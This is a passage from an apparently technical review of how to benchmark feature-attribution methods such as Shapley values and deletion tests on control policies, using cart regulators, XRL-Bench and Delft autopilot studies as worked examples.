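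The formula can also assign most of the credit to an input the controller doesn't use. The law u = −x₂ does not depend on position. At (2, −1) it gives a force of +1, and with r = −0.8 the formula assigns +0.8 to position and +0.2 to velocity. The interventional values are 0 for position and +1 for velocity.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit. The conditional version gave it some credit, and gave the other inputs less than the interventional version did.

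### True to the model or true to the data

Sarpong and Commey summarise the disagreement over conditional and interventional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional values confuse association with causation, and recommend interventional values for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, object that computing interventional values involves evaluating the model at points that don't occur in the data, and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs. Their objection applies to the policy with two position readings.

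Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose, and they ran an experiment for each. For the interventional version, they trained a logistic regression on loan data to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. However, for a linear model, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change this replacement makes, so the interventional version had a built-in advantage.

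The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. When they used a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes, the interventional values spread the credit too. Crediting an input that the model ignores can help someone looking for genes, but it is an error when the aim is to check what the model does. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanations of models.

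In reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version, with data from the policy's own steady-state distribution. They prove that when some inputs are missing, the conditional average approximates the full policy's action probabilities with the lowest mean squared error of any policy that receives only the remaining inputs. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) use the same definition to account for correlations. They then use the resulting values to turn trained policies for two classic control tasks into simpler ones.

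This argument is reasonable if the question is what a policy would do with less information. It is less helpful in a test of faithfulness, because conditional values depend on the policy only through its actions on the data. Two policies that take the same actions on the data get the same values even if they use different sensors, as the policies on the slow line do. A program could get a perfect score on the test by computing the values from recorded states and forces, without running the network.

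Interventional values can distinguish such policies, but only because they use the network's output at states the policy does not usually reach, where that output may differ from the known controller's.

The conditional version is also harder to use in practice, because it requires expectations that are hard to estimate (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023). For Gaussian inputs and a linear control law, Chen and colleagues derive them exactly. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the result can be reused for every state. For other data, a disagreement with the reference may come from the estimator.

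### A causal ordering for a robot arm

A third version asks what happens to the other inputs when someone changes one of them. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed, let an input influence the inputs that come after it in a causal ordering, but not those before it. The user has to supply the ordering. For the cart at (2, −1), with unit variances and r = −0.8, the results are:

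| Version | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −2.00 | +1.73 |
| Conditional | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Causal, position before velocity | −0.61 | +0.35 |
| Causal, velocity before position | −1.60 | +1.33 |

Neither ordering is clearly right for the cart. Velocity changes the later position, and position changes the later velocity through the controller. An ordering of inputs at a single moment can't represent this loop.

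*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared causal and interventional Shapley values on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The policy received eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four actions moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper. Remman and colleagues trained the policy in two simulators, then recorded 15 episodes on the real arm. They explained three moments from two of these episodes, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever, and used the other 13 episodes as background data.

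The interventional version used KernelSHAP, a common approximation that treats the inputs as independent. The causal ordering put the target angle first, then the joints, then the gripper and the distances, and the lever angle last. The causal version generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. During the pull, the two distances accounted for more than half of KernelSHAP's total magnitude for three of the four actions. The joint angles and the distances carry overlapping information, since both describe where the arm is.

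The two methods differed most at the grasp. KernelSHAP ranked the lever angle highest, and the causal version ranked it lowest overall. Remman and colleagues call the low rank curious, because the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suspect that the causal version gave some of the lever angle's credit to inputs earlier in the ordering.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. Their results support this for the joint angles, which the policy controls directly, but KernelSHAP matches intuition better at the grasp. The study has no reference attribution, so it can't show which version described the network better. The causal ordering was also a compromise. The software required the joints to influence the gripper, which they may not do, and it required a place for the target angle, which Remman and colleagues regard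 as independent of the other inputs. The target is independent at the start of an episode, but once the policy reads it and moves the arm, it influences the joint angles and eventually the lever.

### A sensor that measures only noise

Some inputs carry no information about the quantity of interest but help to clean up another input. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. For a control example, take a cart whose motor sets its velocity directly, so that ẋ = u. With running cost x² + u², the optimal law is u = −x. The position sensor sits on a shaky mount and reads y₁ = x + d, where d is the error from the mount's movement. Another sensor measures this error alone, so y₂ = d. The policy can recover the optimal force exactly:

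u = −y₁ + y₂ = −(x + d) + d = −x

If the mount's movement is independent of the cart's position, y₂ says nothing about where the cart is or what the force should be. But the controller needs it. At x = 2 and d = 1, the readings are 3 and 1, and the force is −2. If x and d are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, three definitions give three different answers for y₂:

| Definition | y₁ | y₂ |
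|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | −3 | +1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| Covariance with the correct force | −1 | 0 |

The interventional values reflect the controller's arithmetic. The conditional value of y₂ is negative because someone who saw only y₁ = 3 would attribute half of the reading to the mount and estimate a position of 1.5. Learning that d is only 1 raises the estimate to 2, which requires more force to the left.

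Stefan Haufe and his colleagues have argued for years that attributions should follow the last row, at least in deciding which inputs can count as important. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model has to predict. In their example, a blood marker is used to predict a disease that is equally common in men and women. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, so a good model uses the patient's sex to correct it. A doctor who sees that sex has a high attribution may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

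To test existing methods, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 8×8-pixel images each, at five signal strengths. The class signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a strong distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel received a larger absolute attribution than a randomly chosen pixel without signal, so random guessing would score 0.5.

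LIME and two methods that shuffle an input's values levelled off at a median of about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Methods that use the covariance of the data scored highest, close to 1 at the strongest signal. One of these is the activation pattern, which multiplies the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its high score is close to guaranteed on this benchmark, because the answer key marks the pixels that vary with the class, and the activation pattern measures how each pixel varies with the classifier's output. If the classifier is accurate, its output closely follows the class, so the activation pattern highlights nearly the same pixels as the answer key.

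Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived formulas for a classifier with two inputs, one informative and one a suppressor. The best classifier weights them in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. In one illustration, with c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is about as large in magnitude as the informative input's. It can be more than twice as large, so keeping only the top-ranked inputs wouldn't solve the problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of Shapley values assign importance to the suppressor, while the activation pattern assigns it none. Removing or shuffling the suppressor also makes the predictions worse, so it counts as important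 under the usual tests of faithfulness.

### Why control is different

The association test can give strange results when applied to a controller. For the regulator with gain (1, √3), unit variances and r = −0.8, the activation pattern is +0.39 for position and −0.93 for velocity. The sign for position is the opposite of its sign in the controller, because carts on the right are usually moving left fast enough to need braking. If r is −0.577, position has no association with the force, so the proposed definition would class it as unimportant even though the controller's purpose is to correct it.

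The feedback loop can also create an association between the correct force and an input the policy ignores. Suppose a trained policy ignores the mount sensor and computes u = −y₁. If the mount's error stays constant during each run, the cart settles at x = −d, where y₁ is zero. The correct force there is −x = d, which equals y₂, so y₂ is perfectly associated with the correct force. If the policy instead uses y₂ to cancel the error perfectly, the association is zero. The test would therefore reject a faithful attribution for the good policy and accept one that credits the unused y₂ for the bad policy.

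*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may have no real-world effect on the target variable. This matters to a patient who wants to know what to change, since altering a recorded value doesn't cure a disease. In a control system, however, changing a suppressor can affect the outcome because the controller acts on it. If the mount sensor sticks at zero while d is 1, the force becomes −(x + 1) and the cart stops one metre to the left of its target position. An engineer deciding which sensors need a backup should therefore look at the controller's weights and ignore the association test.

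Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing an input's influence on the output can help with debugging, but maintain that it is insufficient without the distribution of the data. *Feature salience* (2026) gives a reason that applies to control. A model may give weight to a watermark in an image because it has learned a shortcut or because it is removing the watermark's effect, and the attribution alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Similarly, an engineer can't tell from a weight of +1 on y₂ alone whether the policy is cancelling the mount's movement or responding to it by mistake. The engineer also needs the weight on y₁ and the relation between the two sensors.

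Haufe himself made the most substantial revision of the association test. Martin and Haufe (2026) say in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one input at a time is not enough, because some inputs are informative only in combination. Their example is a target equal to the product of two independent inputs. The example fails as printed, with inputs of 0 or 1, because a single input of 0 determines the product. It works with inputs of −1 or +1, since neither input alone gives any information about the product and together they determine it. Under the 2021 definition, neither input would be important.

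Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that accounts for causes. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test. Ordinary conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because it explains a high reading. Their version instead treats the other inputs as if someone had set them, and breakfast gets no credit. Using it requires knowing what causes what, which is seldom possible with medical data but easy in a simulator whose equations the experimenter wrote. The causal graph can't contain loops, so a graph for a controller would have to represent successive time steps separately. Their version also measures importance for the target rather than a model's output, so it isn't a reference for what a trained policy computes.

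### What a benchmark has to declare

Whether a method is wrong about y₂ depends on the question the benchmark is meant to answer. If the question is what the policy computes, the reference for y₂ is +1 and a method that returns zero has failed. Zero is correct, however, if the question is which readings carry information about the correct force. A closed-loop benchmark must also specify whether "the target" is the force that the policy applies or the force that a correct controller would apply, because the two can differ when the policy is imperfect.

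It then has to state the rule for absent inputs, because the method's name doesn't specify it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues ran SHAP with an option that accounts for correlations, while Remman and colleagues' KernelSHAP ignored them, and on the cart that choice changes an attribution from +1.73 to −0.05. For a causal version, it also has to state the ordering. For a conditional version, it has to state the estimator, so that a tester can tell an estimation error from a wrong attribution.

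The benchmark should specify the background data as carefully as the gain. For a conditional or causal reference, it should publish the policy that generated the data, the starting states, the disturbances and the resulting covariance matrix. Retraining the policy changes the data, so the tester has to recompute the reference even if its definition stays the same.

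## Scoring attributions and the controls a score needs

Once a benchmark has fixed its definition and its background data, every test state has a reference attribution, and the next job is to measure how far a method's output is from it. Take the double integrator with gain (1, 1.732) on a slope, with the tilt sensor from the earlier example, and add a thermometer as an inert input. The cart is at position 2 with velocity −1, and the slope pulls it to the right with a force of 0.5. Relative to a cart at rest on the target on level ground, the reference attribution for position, velocity, tilt and temperature is (−2, +1.732, −0.5, 0). Two methods return:

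- Method A: (−1, +0.866, −0.25, 0)
- Method B: (−1.8, +1.9, +0.1, +0.3)

Method A halves every contribution, which could easily happen in practice. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) has a stray factor of one half in its formula for integrated gradients on a linear model, and code that followed the formula would return exactly Method A's numbers. Method B gets the two large contributions roughly right but is noisy.

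### Five scores that disagree

Let a be the method's attribution, r the reference attribution and d the number of inputs. The usual scores are:

- Error per input: (1/d) · Σ |aᵢ − rᵢ|
- Cosine similarity: Σ aᵢrᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σrᵢ²), which is 1 if the two attributions differ only by a positive factor
- Sign agreement: the fraction of inputs with a nonzero reference for which aᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign
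- Rank correlation: 1 − 6·ΣDᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)), where Dᵢ is the difference between input i's two ranks and there are no ties
- Inert share: Σ|aᵢ| over the inert inputs, divided by Σ|aᵢ| over all inputs

| Score | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per input | 0.529 | 0.317 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.964 | A |
| Sign agreement | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| Rank correlation, by size | 1 | 0.6 | A |
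| Inert share | 0% | 7.3% | A |

Method B is better for finding how much force each reading accounts for, but method A is better if an engineer only wants to know which sensors matter most.

A score's name does not fully specify how to compute it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks inputs by absolute value, as the table does. If we rank the signed values instead, method B's order matches the reference exactly and its rank correlation rises from 0.6 to 1. The same paper describes scores that use only the k most important inputs. With k = 2, method B has a feature agreement of 1, because it picks the right two inputs, and a rank agreement of 0, because it puts them in the wrong order.

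Completeness is a poor score because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods with this property pass trivially. On the cart, an attribution that assigned the entire force of −0.768 to the thermometer would also pass.

Averaging the error over many states gives most of the weight to states far from the target, where contributions are large. Dividing each error by Σ|rᵢ| corrects this. Dividing by the force does not work, because the contributions can nearly cancel. On level ground at (2, −1), the force has magnitude 0.268, while Σ|rᵢ| is 3.732.

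### The choice of test states

The cart whose motor can push with at most one unit of force shows how much the test states matter. Suppose a benchmark scores gradient times input against integrated gradients from the zero state. The two agree exactly until the motor reaches its limit, where gradient times input drops to zero. The score therefore depends on how many test states have the motor at its limit:

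| Test states | Motor at its limit |
|---|---|
| Within 0.3 m and 0.3 m/s of rest on the target | 0% |
| 20-second runs from rest at 4 metres | 6% |
| 5-second runs from rest at 4 metres | 25% |
| Uniform over ±5 m and ±5 m/s | 88% |

With the same method and the same controller, a benchmark could report a perfect score or a failure at nearly nine states in ten.

Real systems are nearly linear close to equilibrium, so the reference is most reliable there, but most methods also agree there. The contributions are also tiny, so a small numerical error can badly distort the cosine similarity. Trajectories contain the states that users will ask about, though long runs consist mostly of states near the target. Uniform sampling covers the rest of the state space, including regions where a trained policy may not follow the known controller. A benchmark should report scores separately for near-equilibrium,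 trajectory and uniformly sampled states, along with the policy's error at each.

Successive states on one trajectory are nearly identical, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand independent states. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026), a study of robot policies, treats each task as one observation and resamples whole tasks to compute confidence intervals. A control benchmark can do the same with whole runs.

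### Random attributions and trivial rules

A score of 0.6 means little unless we know what a useless method would score. A method that ranks four inputs at random has a 5 in 24 chance of reaching a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with the correct order, so method B's result at a single state is weak evidence that it works. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models of tabular data, includes a method that assigns random importance to each input. Adding one to any benchmark takes almost no work.

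A second control should use the input and ignore the policy. The simplest one scores each input by the size of its reading. If the thermometer in the example shows 0.1, the scores are (2, 1, 0.5, 0.1), which give a rank correlation of 1 and an inert share of 2.8 per cent, both better than method B's. If the thermometer shows 20, the inert share rises to 85 per cent. Inert inputs should therefore vary over about the same range as the inputs the controller uses, or the choice of units will raise or lower a method's score.

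For images, Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in a picture and involves no model. Its output closely resembled some saliency maps.

### Repeated runs

Many attribution methods sample at random, so the error in a single run combines sampling error and bias. For each input, the average squared error over many runs is the square of the bias plus the variance, and averaging the attributions from n independent runs divides the variance by n. Suppose method B's velocity attribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. The average of 100 runs then has a standard error of 0.02. If that average is 1.9 and the correct value is 1.732, the gap is about eight standard errors and must be bias. Method A returns the same numbers every time, so all of its error is bias.

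The tester has to average the attributions across runs before scoring them. The error per input is never negative, so scoring each run and then averaging the scores gives a positive error even for an unbiased method.

Kim and Park ran a check of this kind on their own Shapley software, which samples random orders of the inputs. They built three simulated games small enough that they could compute the exact Shapley values, tried six sample sizes from 2 to 512 orders, and repeated each condition 64 times. With 128 orders, the mean absolute error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation above 0.89 in all three games. These results show that the sampling works, but not that a Shapley value is the right definition of contribution, because the exact values used the same definition.

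### Randomising the network's weights

The weight-randomisation test asks whether an attribution depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute attributions for a trained network on a set of test inputs.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values, and compute the attributions again on the same inputs.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue layer by layer until the whole network is random.
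4. After each step, measure the similarity between the new attributions and the original ones.
5. As a separate experiment, randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained.

If randomizing the policy's weights barely changes the attributions, they reflect something other than the learned policy, and the method is unsuitable for debugging. On image classifiers, gradients changed as they should, but guided backpropagation's attributions hardly changed even when every weight was random.

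The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the score. When the maps were compared by absolute value, their rank correlation with the originals stayed high after several layers were randomised, and the outline of the bird in one picture was still visible. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The cart shows why the two scores differ. At (2, −1), gradient times input ranks position above velocity. If we replace the gain with two independent random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, position still ranks higher 70 per cent of the time, because its reading is twice as large, but each sign is right only half the time. Control attributions should be compared with their signs, because the sign gives the direction in which a reading pushes the action.

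Passing the test proves little by itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Method A would pass, as would a program that returned new random numbers on every call. The test also doesn't need a known controller, so researchers have been able to run it on Atari policies.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of networks that plan delivery routes, uses randomised weights differently. It removes the input with the highest gradient attribution and counts how often the network's decision changes. The decision changed in 47 to 49 per cent of steps for trained networks and in 12 to 27 per cent for randomised ones. This gap may reflect differences between the networks as much as the quality of the gradient attributions, since a randomised network might be less sensitive to losing any input. A control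 that removed random inputs from the trained network would separate the two explanations.

### Tests that remove inputs

Most published evaluations have no known answer to compare against, so they test attributions by deleting inputs, as in the fidelity test for reinforcement learning agents mentioned earlier. Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which removing the inputs rated unimportant should do little harm.

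These tests can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the selected inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain. (Keeping everything is trivially sufficient, as Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, note for graph networks.) Infidelity perturbs the input by a random amount I and compares the resulting change with the change that the attribution φ predicts:

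E[ (φᵀI − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Shanklin and colleagues show that for each pair of these tests, there are cases where the two prefer opposite explanations of the same output.

The cart is such a case. For the linear law f(x) = −Kx, the difference inside the square is (φ + K)ᵀI, so the gradient, −K, has zero infidelity. The contributions at (2, −1) are (−2, +1.732), and their infidelity is 13 if both perturbations are independent with unit variance. Infidelity therefore rates the gradient as perfect and the contributions as poor. Deletion gives the opposite result, because setting a reading to zero changes the force by exactly that reading's contribution.

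Deletion tests sometimes can't distinguish between attribution methods that highlight different inputs. In *Two Black Boxes*, gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT highlighted different groups of inputs, but removing each method's top-ranked input changed the same share of decisions to within 0.02.

### Deletion in a closed loop

In a closed loop, removing an input changes all the later states, so the natural measure of harm is the cost of the whole run. On the double integrator, however, this measure can't show which of the two inputs matters more. If the cart starts at (2, −1) and the velocity reading is replaced with zero at every step, the control law becomes u = −x₁ and the cart oscillates indefinitely, like the earlier one whose policy had learned to rely on friction. If position is deleted instead, the law becomes u = −1.732x₂, which brakes the cart to a stop 1.42 metres from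 the target. Neither cart comes to rest on the target, so both keep accumulating cost and the total is infinite in both cases.

Shapley values based on performance also have this problem. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the worth of a set of inputs as the expected return when the policy has access only to those inputs. For the cart, that return is minus infinity with position alone, velocity alone or neither, so the Shapley formula would have to subtract infinity from infinity.

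A time limit makes the costs finite, but it doesn't make the ranking meaningful for the force. In the long run, the cost grows by an average of 7.5 per second with velocity deleted and about 2 with position deleted, so the totals mainly reflect how long the experimenter runs the simulation. Velocity also ranks first from every other starting state if the run is long enough. From rest at 2 metres, position accounts for the whole force and velocity for none of it, yet the cost grows by 6 per second with velocity deleted and 4 with position deleted. Velocity feedback is essential for stopping the cart, but that is a fact about the whole run. A benchmark that used it to score attributions of the force at one state would penalise correct ones.

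Removing an input works better if the removal is brief. *BXRL* (2026) describes two versions of the performance test by Beechey and colleagues, one that changes the policy at all states and one that changes it only at the state in question. For the regulator, applying a force u instead of the optimal force u* for a short time Δt adds about (u − u*)²Δt to the total cost. At (2, −1), the squared contributions of position and velocity are 4 and 3, so deleting position for 0.01 seconds adds about 0.04 and deleting velocity adds about 0.03. This ranks the inputs in the same order as the force attribution. When the deletion lasts 0.2 seconds, the order reverses, with added costs of 0.73 for position and 0.86 for velocity.

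Kim and Park tested deletion in closed loop on a much larger system, a robot policy that receives two camera views, the arm's position readings and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 simulated tasks into phases and treated one type of input during one phase as a block. To delete a block, they replaced that input, then let the robot continue from wherever it ended up. Their deletion score measures the loss in success rate after deleting one to five blocks. Their closed-loop method scored 0.810, ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278.

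The random ranking makes these numbers much easier to interpret. However, the method has a built-in advantage because it computes its attributions the same way the test works, by replacing blocks with average inputs and recording success. A success rate also can't fall below zero, so two different deletions that make the robot fail every time get the same score, just as the two deletions on the cart both give infinite cost.

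### Inputs the policy has never seen

Deletion also gives the network unfamiliar inputs. When the regulator drives the cart from rest, it overshoots the target by less than half a per cent, so in such runs the cart practically never passes the target at 1 m/s. Replacing position with zero at (2, −1) produces that combination. The formula −Kx still gives a sensible output there, but a network trained only on these runs may not. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling inputs can similarly force a model to extrapolate into regions where it was never trained. In a closed loop the errors can build up, because an odd action leads to more unfamiliar states.

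The value that replaces a deleted input can also change how attribution methods rank. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) replaced deleted pixels with black, white, random or uniform values. The ranking depended on this choice for most of the tests, and for two tests the correlation between rankings from different replacement values was sometimes below 0.2. Retraining the policy without the deleted input avoids unfamiliar readings, but the test then evaluates a different policy, which may have learned to do without that input.

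### XRL-Bench

The main benchmark for attribution methods in reinforcement learning works this way. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, trained policies for six games and stored the states and actions they produced. Four of the games supply lists of numbers: Cart Pole (4 inputs), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty (520). The other two, Breakout and Pong, supply images. The benchmark has four fidelity scores and one stability score:

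- AIM is the share of actions that stay the same after the most important inputs are set to zero. Lower is better.
- AUM is the same share after the least important inputs are set to zero. Higher is better.
- PGI is the change in the network's output when a little noise is added to the most important inputs. Higher is better.
- PGU is the same change for the least important inputs. Lower is better.
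- RIS is the largest relative change in the attribution after a small change in the input, divided by the relative size of that change. Lower is better.

On Cart Pole, where the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the results for four of the seven methods were:

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
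| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduce in the same paper, came first on AIM and AUM but sixth of seven on PGI. Adding noise to the inputs it ranked lowest changed the output more than adding noise to those it ranked highest. Across the four games with numerical inputs, it scored best in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons. Xiong and colleagues attribute its weaker PGI and PGU results to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces.

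A simpler explanation may be that the methods measure different things. Setting an input to zero tests its contribution, while adding a little noise tests the network's sensitivity to it, and these two measures ranked the readings in opposite orders on the double integrator. Another possible cause is that TabularSHAP explains decision trees trained to imitate the policy's recorded actions, and those trees may use the inputs differently from the network. The benchmark can't show which of these explanations is right, because it has no independent record of what the Cart Pole network uses.

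Other design choices make the scores harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues ranked each method's inputs by both absolute and signed value, and kept whichever ranking gave the better score. They tested the masked inputs on stored states without letting the changed actions affect the game. They also report no scores for a random attribution. In Flappy Bird, zeroing the inputs ranked least important changed the action more often than zeroing those ranked most important, for every method except TabularSHAP. Doing nothing is about ten times as common as flapping, and without a random control it is hard to know whether the methods failed or this imbalance distorted the score.

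The stability score does not measure correctness, since an attribution that never changes gets a perfect RIS of zero. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), infidelity rose sharply as more layers of a network were randomised, while a similar stability score barely changed.

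## Experiments on low-dimensional controllers

Some control policies are so small, or so nearly linear, that an experimenter could work out from the weights how the network uses its inputs, and so supply the record that XRL-Bench lacks. One example is an autopilot studied at Delft University of Technology.

### An autopilot with fifty weights

In the Delft master's thesis *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, van Zijl (2022) examined a learned autopilot for a simulated Cessna Citation business jet. One network moves the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, and a second moves the ailerons and rudder. The elevator network has four inputs: the pitch rate, the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the pitch angle, and the pitch-rate error (the actual pitch rate minus the commanded one).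 It has ten hidden units and no bias terms, so it has only 50 weights.

The autopilot keeps learning in flight, but Shapley software can only explain a fixed function. Van Zijl therefore searched a 270-second flight for stretches in which the weights barely changed, and froze the weights at their values in the middle of each stretch. For the elevator, these stretches covered 77 per cent of the flight. Van Zijl used DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences from background states through the network.

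Within each stretch, every input's Shapley value changed linearly with that input, so the network had learned a nearly linear control law. Van Zijl attributes this to the small network and the simple task. Part of the reason may be that the elevator moved only about one degree from its resting position, while the network's output can reach about 20 degrees. Over that twentieth of its range, the output unit's curve differs from a straight line by less than 0.1 per cent.

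Van Zijl then fitted a straight line to each input's Shapley values and compared the frozen network's output with the sum of the Shapley values and the sum of the fitted lines. All three matched. The sum of the Shapley values had to match because of completeness. The match with the fitted lines shows that the frozen network was close to linear, so this is a test against network ground truth, but it checks only the total, not the individual slopes. When the aircraft follows its commands well, some inputs move together, so several sets of slopes can fit, as on the cart's slow line.

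The slopes also depend on how the inputs are written. Averaged over the flight, the elevator's slopes were −0.408 for pitch rate and +0.746 for the pitch-rate error. A positive elevator angle pushes the nose down, so the negative slope seems to make a pitching motion worse. Van Zijl calls it destabilising in theory, suggests that it counteracts the aircraft's natural damping, and notes that the larger slope on the error keeps the whole law stabilising. If q is the pitch rate and q_ref the commanded rate, the two terms combine to

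−0.408q + 0.746(q − q_ref) = 0.338q − 0.746q_ref

The same law therefore has a negative slope for pitch rate when the other input is the error and a positive slope when the other input is the command, and neither sign is an attribution error.

### Flying the fitted law

Van Zijl also replaced the autopilot with a fixed linear law that used the average slopes, and flew a similar mission. The aircraft remained stable and rolled almost as before, but its pitch rate stayed offset from the commanded rate. This offset is weak evidence against the Shapley values, because the original autopilot had been adjusting its weights throughout the flight, possibly in response to changes in airspeed, and the average slopes left those adjustments out. Many different gains can keep an aircraft stable, so the stable flight is only weak evidence in favor of the values.

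A simulated failure gives a better test because we can predict how the slopes should change. After 67 seconds, the simulator multiplied every aileron command by 0.25. To fly as before, the autopilot had to make its aileron slopes about four times as steep and keep its rudder slopes unchanged. The Shapley analysis showed steeper aileron slopes, and the aileron commands, after multiplication by 0.25, returned to their earlier range. About 50 seconds after the failure, the aircraft was following its roll commands closely again.

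The rudder's slopes also became steeper, contrary to the prediction. Peak sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft flies partly sideways, grew from about 0.1 to 0.5 degrees, which suggests that the policy itself had changed for the worse rather than that the attributions were wrong. Van Zijl suspects that the rudder changed because it shares hidden units with the ailerons.

### Close to a stall

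Normal flight is nearly linear, so a linear policy is unsurprising there. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same kind of autopilot in harder conditions. In two manoeuvres it had to follow an oscillating pitch-rate command at 56 to 58 m/s, just above the stall speed of about 55 m/s. In the third it had to follow a roll-rate command at 13 degrees of sideslip. Training took 500 to 1,000 simulated seconds, compared with about 60 in normal flight, and it failed about half the time on the slower of the two pitch manoeuvres.

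The Shapley values again followed straight lines. To check the fitted linear laws, the researchers fed them the recorded flight states and compared their outputs with the autopilot's actual commands. The outputs for the ailerons and rudder matched closely. For the faster pitch manoeuvre, the linear law's output had the right shape but the wrong size for most of the record, and for the slower one it did not reproduce a second oscillation in the elevator.

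The weights changed during the stretches analysed, by 7 to 8 per cent of the largest weight in the pitch manoeuvres and by 1.9 per cent in the roll manoeuvre. Small changes can matter because the contributions nearly cancel. In the faster pitch manoeuvre, the pitch rate and its command contribute tens of degrees in opposite directions. If each contributes 20 degrees, a 5 per cent change in one moves the elevator by one degree.

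The researchers then divided the faster manoeuvre into ten pieces and one cycle of the slower manoeuvre into six, and repeated the analysis with each piece's own weights. The match improved, which supports their explanation that the autopilot was switching continuously between linear laws. Some of the lines also curved during stalls and recoveries, mainly at strongly negative pitch rates and angles of attack above 12.5 degrees. The original Shapley values may therefore have been accurate for the frozen network but not for the autopilot, which was using different weights most of the time.

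The two Delft studies report opposite slopes for pitch rate, negative in normal flight and positive near the stall. This may be because de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen plot the command as a separate input instead of plotting the error, which the equation above shows can reverse the sign on its own. The slope for angle of attack also changes from negative to positive, and rewriting the pitch-rate error can't explain that.

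The study's attributions don't show whether the trained autopilot relies on the commanded sideslip. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen infer that it doesn't, because the command's Shapley value was always zero. But the command was 13 degrees in every state they analysed, including the background states. It never differed from its background average, so a linear law would have given it a Shapley value of zero whatever its weight. Varying the command would show whether the autopilot uses it.

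### How much background data is enough

Both studies used 200 background states for most of their analyses, without a firm rule for choosing the number. Van Zijl found that the fitted lines still matched the frozen network when only 20 background states were used. This would be expected of a nearly linear policy, because changing the background states moves each line up or down without changing its slope.

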